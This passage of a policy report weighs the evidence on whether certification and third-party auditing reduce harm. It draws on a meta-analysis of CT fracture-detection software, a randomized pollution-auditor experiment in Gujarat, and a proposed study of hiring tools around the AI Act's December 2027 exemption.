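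None of the studies above compares certified products with uncertified equivalents on the same patients or applicants. The closest is *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* (2026), by Husarek, Fuchss and colleagues, which combines 44 studies of software that looks for fractures on CT scans. In tests on data from outside the developers' own institutions, the software found 85% of fractures on average. The commercial products, which the team identified mainly from registers of CE-marked and FDA-authorised devices, found between 68% and 80%. These figures do not support the idea that approved products are more accurate than unapproved ones. They also do not show that approval makes software worse, because the studies involved different patients and bones, and researchers may be more likely to publish a new program that does well.

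There is better evidence that the way an assessor works can affect harm, although it comes from pollution control. *Null Compliance* cites studies that found false readings in the reports of third-party pollution auditors. One, by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues, was an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For a randomly selected group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories in this group reduced their pollution. The experiment compared two kinds of audit, so it does not show what would happen without any. Pollution from a chimney is also easier to measure than unfairness in a ranking.

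The AI Act will allow a more direct comparison, because it exempts hiring tools already on the market when its rules take effect in December 2027. Researchers could submit the same pairs of applications to tools launched shortly before and shortly after that date. Companies with poor tools have a reason to launch early, however, which could bias the comparison. Authorities could get a more reliable answer by randomly choosing which providers to inspect in the first year, then testing the tools of inspected and uninspected providers a year later.
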